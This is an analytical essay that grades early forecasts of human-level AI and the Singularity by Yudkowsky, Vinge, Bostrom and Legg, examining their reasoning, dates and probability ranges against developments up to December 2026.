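Yudkowsky's predictions use a scale he called "Current Rate No Singularity". A date on this scale is when a technology would arrive if the world carried on as it was, with no special effort and no help from the other technologies on his list. He predicted AI in 2020, people re-engineered to be more rational in 2015, devices linking brains to computers to raise intelligence in 2020, and the uploading of human minds into computers in 2040. He described these dates as "just my numbers - best guesses".

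Yudkowsky arrived at the target by comparing two of the dates. He reasoned that if nanotechnology was due in 2010 and AI in 2020, the world would probably be destroyed before anyone built an AI that could protect it, so somebody had to bring AI forward by at least ten years. He thought money and effort could speed up AI research fairly easily, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up. He wrote elsewhere in the plan that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020, but that the deadline looked more and more like 2005.

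Yudkowsky planned for volunteers to write a programming language called Flare and an open-source AI architecture called Aicore. Companies would use early versions to find bugs in their software, and their money would pay for better versions. Eventually a seed AI would run on rented supercomputers. He thought building a mind required an industry because no single project could realistically raise enough money for something so complicated.

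He hoped to raise very little money at first, guessing that $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years with two programmers. He admitted that even a couple of dozen staff might not be enough to reach the Singularity by 2005 or 2010. Nobody carried out the plan in this form. After he co-founded the Singularity Institute that July, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete and that a private research team would design the seed AI instead.

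By October, the date Yudkowsky had wanted in January to beat the odds was roughly what he and his colleagues expected. In its introduction to the Singularity, as archived on 17 October 2000 and quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, the institute gave a "best guess" that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It warned that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

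### How 2025 became 2008

In January 2001 a subscriber called Jim Fehlinger asked Yudkowsky about these changes. Fehlinger remembered the date as first 2035, then 2025, and now 2008. His memory is the only source for 2035, and he said he was unsure of it. There is better evidence for 2025, because Yudkowsky mentioned the next day that he had once estimated human-equivalent computing power at 10¹⁷ operations a second, available in 2025.

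Yudkowsky told Fehlinger to keep paying the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020. He also gave four reasons for the new date.

The main one was that Yudkowsky believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself. He had previously imagined humanity pooling its computers and programming skill for a final great effort, and only a year earlier he had written that no single project could afford to build a mind. Now he thought a Beowulf network, a set of ordinary computers wired together to work as one, would be enough.

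The second reason was that Yudkowsky now thought a mind needed less computing power than he had estimated. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second (he used a figure of 200), while a desktop computer of 2001 ran through about a billion cycles a second. To react quickly, a brain has to get its results in very few steps, so it uses an enormous number of cells at each step. Yudkowsky compared this to running a spreadsheet on 200-hertz processors, which would take a huge number of them working side by side. A fast computer could do the same work one operation after another, without the extra machinery. He concluded that he could cut his estimate of the computing power required by "three or four orders of magnitude", or a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

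He didn't show how this changed the date, but the arithmetic is simple. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, and a factor of 10,000 is a little over 13. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the cut moves the 2025 date 15 to 20 years earlier.

| Cut in computing power needed | Doublings saved | Years saved at 18 months each | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 | 15 | 2010 |
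| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 20 | 2005 |

His expected date of 2008 falls inside that range. With the two-year doubling from his essay, the same cut moves the date 20 to 27 years earlier, to between 1998 and 2005. The hardware would then have been ready or nearly ready, and only the software would have been missing.

The whole forecast therefore depended on the cut being right, and the argument for it has a gap. A faster processor can do the same operations one after another, but it doesn't reduce how many there are. The total falls only if much of what the brain does in parallel is waste caused by its slowness. That may be partly true, but Yudkowsky had no measurement showing that the waste was a thousandfold or more.

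His third reason was that nanotechnology had moved faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of ideas about the Singularity. The fourth was that he had started asking a different question. He used to ask how ridiculous it was to imagine himself ever collecting a pension, but now he asked how soon he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. The new question calls for an earlier date than the old one, because acting too late is the worse mistake. So part of the move from 2025 to 2008 had nothing to do with evidence about AI.

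Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked where the plans, the money and the evidence were. Yudkowsky answered that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, raised funds or hired anyone. The institute first needed tax-exempt status. Then he had to make the design detailed enough for engineers to work from, find the money and the engineers, and start. He told Atkins she was welcome to write up the argument about the brain for a journal herself. He saw his job as picking the best argument available and making his best guess, "whether peer-reviewed or not".

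That is a defensible way to make a guess when you have to, but it doesn't justify how sure he was. He had told Fehlinger that people could rely on the Singularity having happened by 2025. Since his main argument was unpublished reasoning from a day-old email, he should have left some room for his earlier date.

Four months later, in the last version of "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky wrote that he had a "target date" for the Singularity and did not "project" when it would occur. He wanted it in 2005, and thought he'd have a reasonable chance if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He wrote that the institute wanted to finish in about 2008, the same year he had called "expected" in January.

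Yudkowsky's real guess was about 2008 to 2015, according to a later remark attributed to him. He got the range of 2005 to 2020 by moving both ends outwards until an earlier or later date no longer seemed very likely. People who build ranges this way usually make them too narrow, because they stop as soon as the ends feel safe. In this case, he needed to move the late end much further than the early one.

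### Targets and predictions, graded

The table lists each dated claim by type. It leaves out 2035 because nobody has found that date in Yudkowsky's own words.

| When made | Claim | Kind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2001 | Computers match the brain's raw processing power in 2021 | Prediction about hardware | About right, if the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second |
| 1996 to 2001 | Singularity about four years after human-level AI, so about 2025 | Prediction, conditional on human-level AI in 2021 | Human-level AI was late; no Singularity by 2025 |
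| 1999 | Seed AI passes human level in 2020 | Prediction | Missed by at least six years |
| 1999 | War with nanotechnology before 2015 | Prediction | Wrong |
| 2000 | AI in 2020 without special effort | Prediction | Missed, though not by much if "AI" means human-level AI |
| 2000 | Nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020, at 95% | Probability range | Wrong |
| 2000 | Seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Not met; nobody carried out the plan |
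| October 2000 | AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Prediction, dependent on funding | Wrong |
| January 2001 | Singularity in 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Prediction | Missed by at least 18 years |
| May 2001 | Singularity in 2005 with $100 million a year; institute to finish in about 2008 | Target | Not met; the money never came |

If we treat 2005 and 2010 as targets rather than predictions, Yudkowsky still predicted 2008. A better defense is that the institute never had anything like a hundred million dollars a year in that period, so one could say that nobody tested the forecast. But even with that money, it's hard to believe that a small team with a cluster of ordinary computers would have built human-level AI by 2008. Companies with far more money have since spent years trying, and in 2026 people were still arguing about whether they had succeeded.

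The predictions that relied least on his own insight did best. Both the hardware trend and his estimate for AI at the "current rate" gave dates from 2020 to 2025. His revision from 2025 to 2008 made the forecast worse, whatever the true date turns out to be. The midpoint between the two dates is in 2016, and human-level AI hadn't arrived by then on anyone's definition, so 2025 will be closer than 2008.

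### What the misses say about Yudkowsky's judgement

Yudkowsky's early emails are of interest mainly because he became one of the most influential people warning about AI. In 2022 he wrote that humanity was almost certain to die from it. In June that year Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk more than to those of any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time.

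Garfinkel gave several examples of what he saw as "dramatic and overconfident predictions". The two he considered clear-cut were the nanotechnology forecast and the institute's belief in 2000 and 2001 that it might well build a greater-than-human AI by about 2010. He also said the institute had oversold its programming language, Flare, by claiming it could solve problems that no other language realistically could. He warned that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and that Yudkowsky had been only about 20. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

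In a follow-up, Garfinkel conceded that his post hadn't done enough to support its main conclusion. A list of Yudkowsky's bad forecasts doesn't show how to weigh them against his years of thought and his part in inventing the AI risk arguments. Garfinkel said he should have either defended that step or presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen his examples. He had first meant to present them as the beliefs that drove each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but then realised he couldn't be sure that they had.

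One commenter compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay of the kind you could dig up from anyone's past. Garfinkel did not concede the point, and I think most readers of the emails would agree with him, because very few of the many teenagers who believe the world is about to end help to found an institute to prevent it and spend years on the work.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the post on other grounds. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very hard problem, and wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. He advised correcting for that but still taking the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more seriously than almost anyone else's. In Ngo's view, such a thinker is valuable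 for showing which ideas deserve attention, and much less for giving exact probabilities.

Garfinkel replied that originality and accuracy are separate questions, and that people making decisions need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He and Ngo hardly disagree about the dates, since a year for the Singularity is the sort of precise claim that Ngo would discount. Ngo's defence is a reason to have listened in 2001 when Yudkowsky said that smarter-than-human AI was possible and important, but it doesn't support the 2008 date.

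On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Those forecasts are still part of his record, but it would count in his favour if he had learnt from the mistake. Garfinkel said he couldn't find anywhere that Yudkowsky explained what he had learnt from being wrong about nanotechnology.

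*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an essay attacking forecasts based on the brain's computing power, includes an imagined conversation about "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted seed AI for 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky concedes that the futurist was plainly wrong, but credits him with being wrong in a way that he could notice. He adds in the futurist's defence that in 1999 almost nobody around him was putting probability distributions on things.

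This defense is weaker than it looks. In "The Plan to Singularity", published less than a year after those predictions, Yudkowsky wrote that "beliefs should be expressed in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". He followed this rule for nanotechnology and his budget, but gave a single year for AI, the forecast that mattered most to him.

The cut-off at 2001 is also a little too convenient. Yudkowsky later stopped naming years, but he held the belief that had moved his date from 2025 to 2008 for much longer than he held the date itself. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, as Garfinkel recounts, he still pictured a small team finding some deep insights, going down to a basement and building an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and the AI systems of the 2020s, which companies train with vast amounts of both,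 fit his view better.

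## Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 and Bostrom's first third of the century

Vernor Vinge's window for the Singularity runs to the end of 2030, and the period Nick Bostrom wrote about runs to 2033, so neither forecast has yet succeeded or failed. Vinge also gave a shorter deadline, which passed in 2023. Bostrom built his argument in steps and dated most of them, so several can already be checked. He was right about the speed of computers and mostly wrong about where the software would come from.

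### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge opened his 1993 essay by predicting, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Later in the essay, he wrote that he expected the creation itself within the same period. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated every year without being proved wrong, so Vinge named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

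The two deadlines don't match, because thirty years from the March 1993 symposium ended in March 2023, more than seven years before the end of the window. Some readers have used the earlier date. A blog post, *Anticipating the Singularity* (2008), calculated the deadline as 2023 and mentioned the window in brackets. *Deep Dive The Coming Technological Singularity* (2023) treated the prediction as due that year. When the science fiction convention Norwescon quoted the thirty-year sentence to Vinge and asked whether things were still on track, he answered with the window instead.

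It's fair to treat the window as Vinge's main forecast, since he gave it in order to be more specific. But "within thirty years" still expired in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence. One could defend the opening sentence because it forecasts only "the technological means". If a company builds a superintelligence in 2028 by scaling up methods from 2023, then arguably the means already existed in 2023. This defense doesn't apply to the later sentence, in which he expected people to have created one by 2023.

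Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, though he didn't show how he chose 2005 and 2030. But he described an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the best computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak.

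Vinge may have expected the event fairly early in the window. Later in the essay, he wrote that he would sometimes prefer to be looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", and twenty years from 1993 is 2013. This was a passing remark, so I wouldn't grade it as a forecast, but it fits badly with an arrival in the late 2020s.

### What "surprised" commits him to

Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came outside his window, but "surprised" doesn't specify a probability. Someone who gives rain a 5% chance and someone who gives it 25% could both say they'd be surprised if it rained, although the first would have made the worse forecast if it did. If 2031 begins without a Singularity, Vinge will have been wrong, but nobody will be able to work out how wrong. He also didn't say which years inside the window were likelier, so nobody can calculate how much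 the uneventful years from 2005 to 2026 should count against his forecast.

Nobody created a greater-than-human intelligence before 2005, so the early end of Vinge's window was correct. Yudkowsky had hoped to finish his seed AI in 2005.

Vinge kept repeating 2030, the late end of his range, for the rest of his life. In a 2003 note included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he called the range "reasonable". In his 2010 talk notes, he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future" and kept the same schedule. He told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that he'd be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030, "barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war". He gave the same year in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), but added the condition "If such a development is possible". He died in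 March 2024 (Pesce 2024, *VALE*).

The exception for catastrophes is sensible, because a nuclear war would be weak evidence about whether Vinge had understood the technology. The condition he added in 2018 is more of a problem. If the Singularity hasn't happened by 2030, a defender could say that it must be impossible and that Vinge never claimed otherwise. That condition makes the forecast very hard to refute, so it makes more sense to grade the 1993 version.

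Vinge had doubts in 1993 too, and he described what failure would look like. Hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of such complicated machines. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". In his 2003 note, he said he had left out the strongest objection, that people might have the hardware and still be unable to write the software. He proposed a half-joking law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in computer speed adds the same amount of effectiveness.

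He suggested watching how well people managed large software projects and how well they applied ideas from biology to huge numbers of processors working in parallel. The second was a good choice, because companies avoided much of the software problem by training large neural networks, which are loosely inspired by brain cells, on thousands of chips at once.

People may also argue in 2030 about whether the event has happened. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the change to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century. Everyone would notice a hard takeoff, but people could disagree for years about when a soft one began.

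### The four routes

In 1993 Vinge allowed four routes to the Singularity: AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. In 2010 he still listed the first three but no longer listed biological improvement separately, and he had added "Digital Gaia", his name for a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He thought having so many kinds of project under way was one of the strongest reasons to expect the Singularity.

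Having several routes helps less than it seems to, because they can all fail for the same reason. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depended largely on better hardware, and he later added that the biological route did too, indirectly. If chips had stopped improving in 2003, that would have set back all four.

Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for making people smarter with machines. He thought it would be easier than pure AI because people already have working minds, so the hardest development problems were solved. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and building tools that combined an artist's taste with a computer's ability to generate images. AI has since advanced much faster than any technology for connecting it to a brain.

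Vinge expected the Singularity to be a runaway process in which superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't think the Singularity had arrived. The best evidence that intelligence amplification has already succeeded is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician developed with Claude, but proving a famous theorem doesn't amount to the runaway process Vinge described.

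### Bostrom's two estimates of the brain

Bostrom wrote "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in 1997 and revised it in 1998. In it, he first gave a high and a low estimate of how fast a computer must be to match a human brain.

For the high estimate, he counted signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections called synapses. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he assumed each signal contains 5 bits of information. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he gave as about 10¹⁷.

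The low estimate came from Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that also find edges in images. He estimated how much computing each retinal neuron did and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴ operations a second, or only 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom saw no reason to think the rest of the brain was more efficient than the retina. If anything, he expected evolution to have optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

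The 10¹⁴ figure assumed that programmers could replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that did the same job. He acknowledged that they might not learn how to do that until they had already built a human-level AI that needed more operations.

He then extrapolated from the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He took Moore's law to mean that speed doubled every 18 months, though then-recent figures suggested 12. The low estimate is about six doublings above the 1997 machine, and he expected hardware to reach it between 2004 and 2008. The high estimate is about 17 doublings above it if one uses the exact product, which gives his dates of 2015 and 2024.

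Those dates were for the world's best supercomputers. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get equally powerful machines. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive value beyond about 2012, so the dates for his high estimate depended on the trend continuing after that.

### From fast computers to superintelligence

For the software, Bostrom preferred a "bottom-up" approach, in which a machine would learn from experience as a child does, using methods copied from the brain. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could provide the experience. Neuroscientists would have to find out how the brain learns and what structure it starts with. He didn't expect much from projects like CYC, an encyclopaedia of facts and rules that people had been entering by hand for over a decade.

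Bostrom thought neuroscientists might not need to learn much about the brain. In one experiment on newborn ferrets, researchers fed visual signals, instead of the normal input, to the part of the brain that handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. Likewise, the visual cortex helps people blind since early childhood to read Braille by touch. These findings suggested that the cortex is a fairly general learning system, and that two or three learning rules might be enough to explain it. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012.

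Bostrom's final step was to argue that superintelligence would follow human-level AI before long, though he didn't say how many years he meant. Much as Yudkowsky did, he expected human-level AIs to help build better ones, and faster hardware alone to speed up their thinking. Companies would also have a strong reason to invest more. And once one AI had mastered a subject, others could copy what it had learnt without repeating the training, which people can't do.

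The argument from speed is weaker than the others. Bostrom called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superintelligence", and Vinge had used a similar term in 1993. Vinge asked whether a sped-up dog's mind would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". A fast copy of an ordinary person could get through a lot of research, but it wouldn't automatically meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

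### How strongly Bostrom committed himself

In his abstract, Bostrom said he was outlining "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist by about 2033, which many people would take as a prediction. He was more cautious in his conclusion, where he called it "not implausible" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for this within 15 years. He gave no overall probability until the last of four postscripts.

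The first, in October 1998, changed none of his dates. He reported that the US government had ordered a computer for 2000 that would be capable of 10¹³ operations a second, which was on trend or slightly ahead.

In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was moving somewhat faster than expected, and that software progress was harder to measure. IBM planned to have its Blue Gene machine running at over 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005. Since such machines got their speed from many processors, he now thought it made more sense to track how much computing a fixed sum could buy than how fast a single processor ran.

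By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a quarter of the speed Bostrom had mentioned in 2000 but more than the low estimate for the brain. He described the new Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate a small column of cortex in great detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a hundred times his high estimate. Blue Gene/L's speed would have to double another 16 times to reach that, which would take until 2022 at one doubling a year or until 2030 at one every 18 months. Bostrom didn't extend his dates, because he saw 2 × 10¹⁹ as an upper limit on what an AI would need. He noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

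The postscript of March 2008 matters most for grading. In it, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and hadn't meant to deny that there was also a case against. All things considered, he gave "less than a 50% probability to superintelligence being developed by 2033". This is clearer than Vinge's "surprised", but it could mean any probability below 50%. He also wrote it ten years after the paper, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 1998.

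### Grading the argument part by part

| Part of the argument | Bostrom's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ operations a second | 2004 to 2008 | Right; Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005 |
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | Right; the American machine Summit passed it in 2018 |
| Leading AI labs get machines as powerful | Within ten years of each date above | Right |
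| Neuroscientists know enough to copy the brain's methods | About 2012 | Wrong |
| Superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI | None | Untested |
| Superintelligence | By 2033, at under 50% | Open |

His hardware dates were good. Speeds doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to 2005 and about every 17 months from 2005 to 2018, both within the range he had assumed. He had allowed for AI researchers having to wait for the best machines, but companies paid for their own. Shortform's *#2525* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bostrom on Joe Rogan's podcast, reports that AI has moved from small academic projects to data centres costing billions of dollars.

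The software did not come from copying the brain, at least not in the way he described. Artificial neural networks borrow the brain's general idea of simple units whose connections change as they learn, but researchers had used that idea for decades before 1997. In 2012 neuroscientists couldn't explain how the cortex learns in enough detail for anyone to program it, and AI companies have made most of their progress since then without that knowledge.

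Bostrom was also wrong about backpropagation, the method that worked. It trains a network by measuring the error in its output and adjusting each connection to reduce that error. He called it biologically unrealistic and thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Companies now use it to train language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. He also worried that it needed someone to supply the right answers, which is difficult outside specialised tasks. Language models largely avoid this problem by learning to predict the next word in existing text, which already contains the answer.

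He still deserves some credit on software. He correctly expected machines that learn to do better than machines full of hand-written rules. He also thought a few general learning methods might be enough for many different abilities, and today's models fit that fairly well, since developers use similar networks for language, images and controlling robots.

His mistake about neuroscience weakens the link between the dates he gave for hardware and the arrival of AI. He estimated the brain's speed because he expected programmers to copy what the brain does. If they use a different method, they might need much more computing power than the brain has, or much less. A superintelligence in 2032 would match his forecast, but it wouldn't show that his reasoning was right.

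The step from human level to superintelligence is untested because people still disagree about whether AI has reached human level. Two of the mechanisms Bostrom described are already visible. AI has sped up AI research at Anthropic, and a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model, each with everything the original learnt. For superintelligence to arrive by 2033, AI would have seven years to overcome its weaknesses in inventing research methods and judging ideas, and then go well beyond the best people in research and nearly every other field.

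### Bostrom on timing in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom now sounds more confident that superintelligence could come soon. "It's all happening now," he told the *London Standard* in an interview quoted in Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025). He said he was impressed by the speed of recent developments and thought the world was on track towards AGI. In July 2026, according to Shortform, he and Rogan agreed that superintelligence could arrive within a few years rather than decades. Shortform's summary is not in his own words, and neither interview provides a probability to compare with the number from 2008.

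His most detailed recent work on timing is about when people should launch a superintelligence, which is a different question from when they will be able to. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, then a launch raises life expectancy when

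(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. For many of the cases he considers, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. If companies or governments took this advice, the pause could push superintelligence past 2030 or 2033 even if the technology were ready sooner. According to Shortform, Bostrom doubts that a voluntary slowdown is feasible, given commercial and national pressures.

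In November 2026, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both windows close later than that, Vinge's by two years, so each man should give Vinge's forecast at least a slightly higher probability than the one he gave here.

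The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord's median date is 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI able to take over the world or at least double the pace of science. Ord doesn't rule out its arriving within nine months. But his median implies at most an even chance by 2033, and Bostrom's superintelligence is probably harder to build, so on Ord's view "less than 50%" would still be a reasonable forecast for 2033.

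## Legg's probability distribution centred on 2025 to 2028

Unlike Vinge and Bostrom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg stated his confidence in numbers. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December 2009, he expanded the single year he had been predicting for a decade into a probability distribution. It peaked at 2025, had a mean of 2028 and gave a 90% chance that "roughly human level AGI" would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

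The log-normal curve that fits this peak and mean has its median at about the end of 2026. Legg says human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can say how accurate his date was. But he also made several smaller predictions whose dates have passed, and the most important of them came true a few years late.

### How he reached the 2020s

Legg began with hardware, using a plot he had made of the LINPACK scores of the fastest supercomputers of the past fifty years. LINPACK measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of equations. He expected the trend to continue, to about 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second (FLOPS) by 2020 and towards 10²⁰ before 2030. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that such growth couldn't last another ten years, and had been wrong both times. Ordinary computers were getting faster too. A PC with two good graphics cards could already do about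 10¹³ FLOPS, and he had read that weaker cards made training deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, around a hundred times faster.

A reader objected that the brain runs on about 30 watts, so something must be wrong with how engineers build computers. Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. If engineers cut the frequency to a tenth, each processor needs a hundredth of the energy. They can then run a hundred processors on the original energy and get ten times as much done, provided the work divides up well. He thought graphics cards were moving computers closer to the brain, which has a huge number of slow cells. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a fast computer could do without that parallelism. AI companies went the way Legg described and train their models on many thousands of graphics chips at once.

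Legg concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because they could test ideas faster and use less efficient algorithms. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both needed an estimate of the brain's processing speed to get a date. Legg didn't use one in his post, so his forecast avoids the largest source of error in theirs, but readers can't reproduce his figure of 2025 from the post.

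Legg looked to neuroscience for the algorithms. His supervisor at University College London, Peter Dayan, had written about how the brain learns from reward. This kind of learning is difficult because a reward often comes long after the action that earned it. Temporal-difference learning deals with the delay by constantly predicting future reward and correcting each prediction using the next one. A chess player who learns this way can learn as soon as a position starts to look worse, without waiting to lose the game. Legg thought there was good evidence that the brain does something similar, though neuroscientists hadn't settled which of three versions it used.

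One commenter had read plenty of neuroscience papers and found nothing in them that would help build an AGI. Legg replied that each fact about the brain was a hint. For example, many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but the brain's use of it suggested that they were wrong. He argued that as the hints accumulated, the range of designs worth trying would shrink exponentially. That is a sensible way to choose what to work on, and reinforcement learning did become central to AI, but it doesn't show how long building an AGI will take.

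Legg called the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, planning and language, the "really tough nut". He couldn't tell how much progress neuroscientists were making on it and expected them to be of little use to AGI builders for at least five years. He therefore looked to machine learning, guessing that within ten years deep belief networks and related methods would produce generative models powerful enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI". A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to predict or produce more of the same.

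Legg expected a machine with two main parts, a large model that learns how the world behaves and a reinforcement learning system that uses the model to act. Companies in 2026 build their strongest systems in roughly this way, first training a model to predict text and other data, then rewarding it for good answers.

Legg told Patel in an October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that this matched the theory he had worked on for his doctorate. The theory describes AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter that adds search and a reward signal to a perfect predictor. No computer could run AIXI, because nothing can compute its predictions exactly. But the theory suggests that building an excellent predictor solves much of the problem of building a general agent.

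In the same interview, Legg explained his date more simply, saying he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He thought computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could exploit large amounts of both would become more and more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. During the 2020s, researchers should then be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and Legg expected this to lead eventually to AGI.

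This is Legg's best argument for the 2020s, and it describes what happened very well. However, he gave it in 2023, after language models had shown how much data mattered, and he didn't mention the growth of data in his 2009 post. His memory may be accurate, but it makes sense to give more weight to what he wrote at the time, which was mostly about supercomputers and the brain.

### The curve behind the numbers

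Legg described his probability distribution as log-normal at the end of 2010 and again at the end of 2011, when he added the assumption that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". A log-normal curve rises steeply and falls away slowly. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as a wait of more than twice the median.

The mode and the mean are enough to work out everything else. Let *m* be the median wait, counted in years from the start of 2010, and let *σ* measure the spread. Then

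mode = *m* × e^(−σ²) = 15

mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2) = 18.

Dividing the mean by the mode gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so *σ* is about 0.35 and *m* is about 16.9 years. That puts the median in December 2026. Dividing and multiplying *m* by e^(1.645σ), or about 1.77, gives a range of 9.5 to 30 years, with a 5% chance left at each end. That range runs from mid-2019 to early 2040.

The month of the median is only approximate. If Legg meant the middle of 2025 and the middle of 2028, the median moves to mid-2027. Counting from 2012, after he mentioned the log-normal a second time, hardly changes the median.

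Most of the difference between the range of 2019 to 2040 and Legg's stated range of 2018 to 2036 comes from a choice of convention. Many different ranges contain 90% of the probability under a lopsided curve. Legg called his a "credibility region", a term statisticians often use for the shortest such range. For the fitted curve, the shortest range runs from early 2018 to mid-2037. That is very close to Legg's, so his three numbers are consistent with each other.

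An answer he gave in June 2011 is harder to reconcile with them. An interviewer asked him for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal with mode 2025 and mean 2028 | Late 2020 | End of 2026 | Mid-2036 |
| Legg's interview answer, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |

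The two forecasts have nearly the same middle date, but the interview answer is much more spread out, especially at the late end. The log-normal gives less than a 1% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050, while Legg put that chance at 10% in the interview. A smooth curve through his three interview dates also puts over a quarter of the probability after 2036, compared with at most a tenth under his 2009 range.

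Six months later he repeated the old mode and mean and said his prediction was unchanged. He may have given the interviewer round numbers without checking them against his curve. Either way, he had two public forecasts in 2011. The choice between them matters little if human-level AI comes by 2030, but a great deal if it takes until the 2040s.

### Whether the range was too narrow

In a comment under the 2009 post, Carl Shulman questioned the width of Legg's range. He doubted that most people with similar ability and similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give dates as tightly clustered as Legg's. To be 90% sure of an 18-year window, Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions. Without one, he should have treated their disagreement as a sign that the evidence didn't settle the question, and spread his probability more widely.

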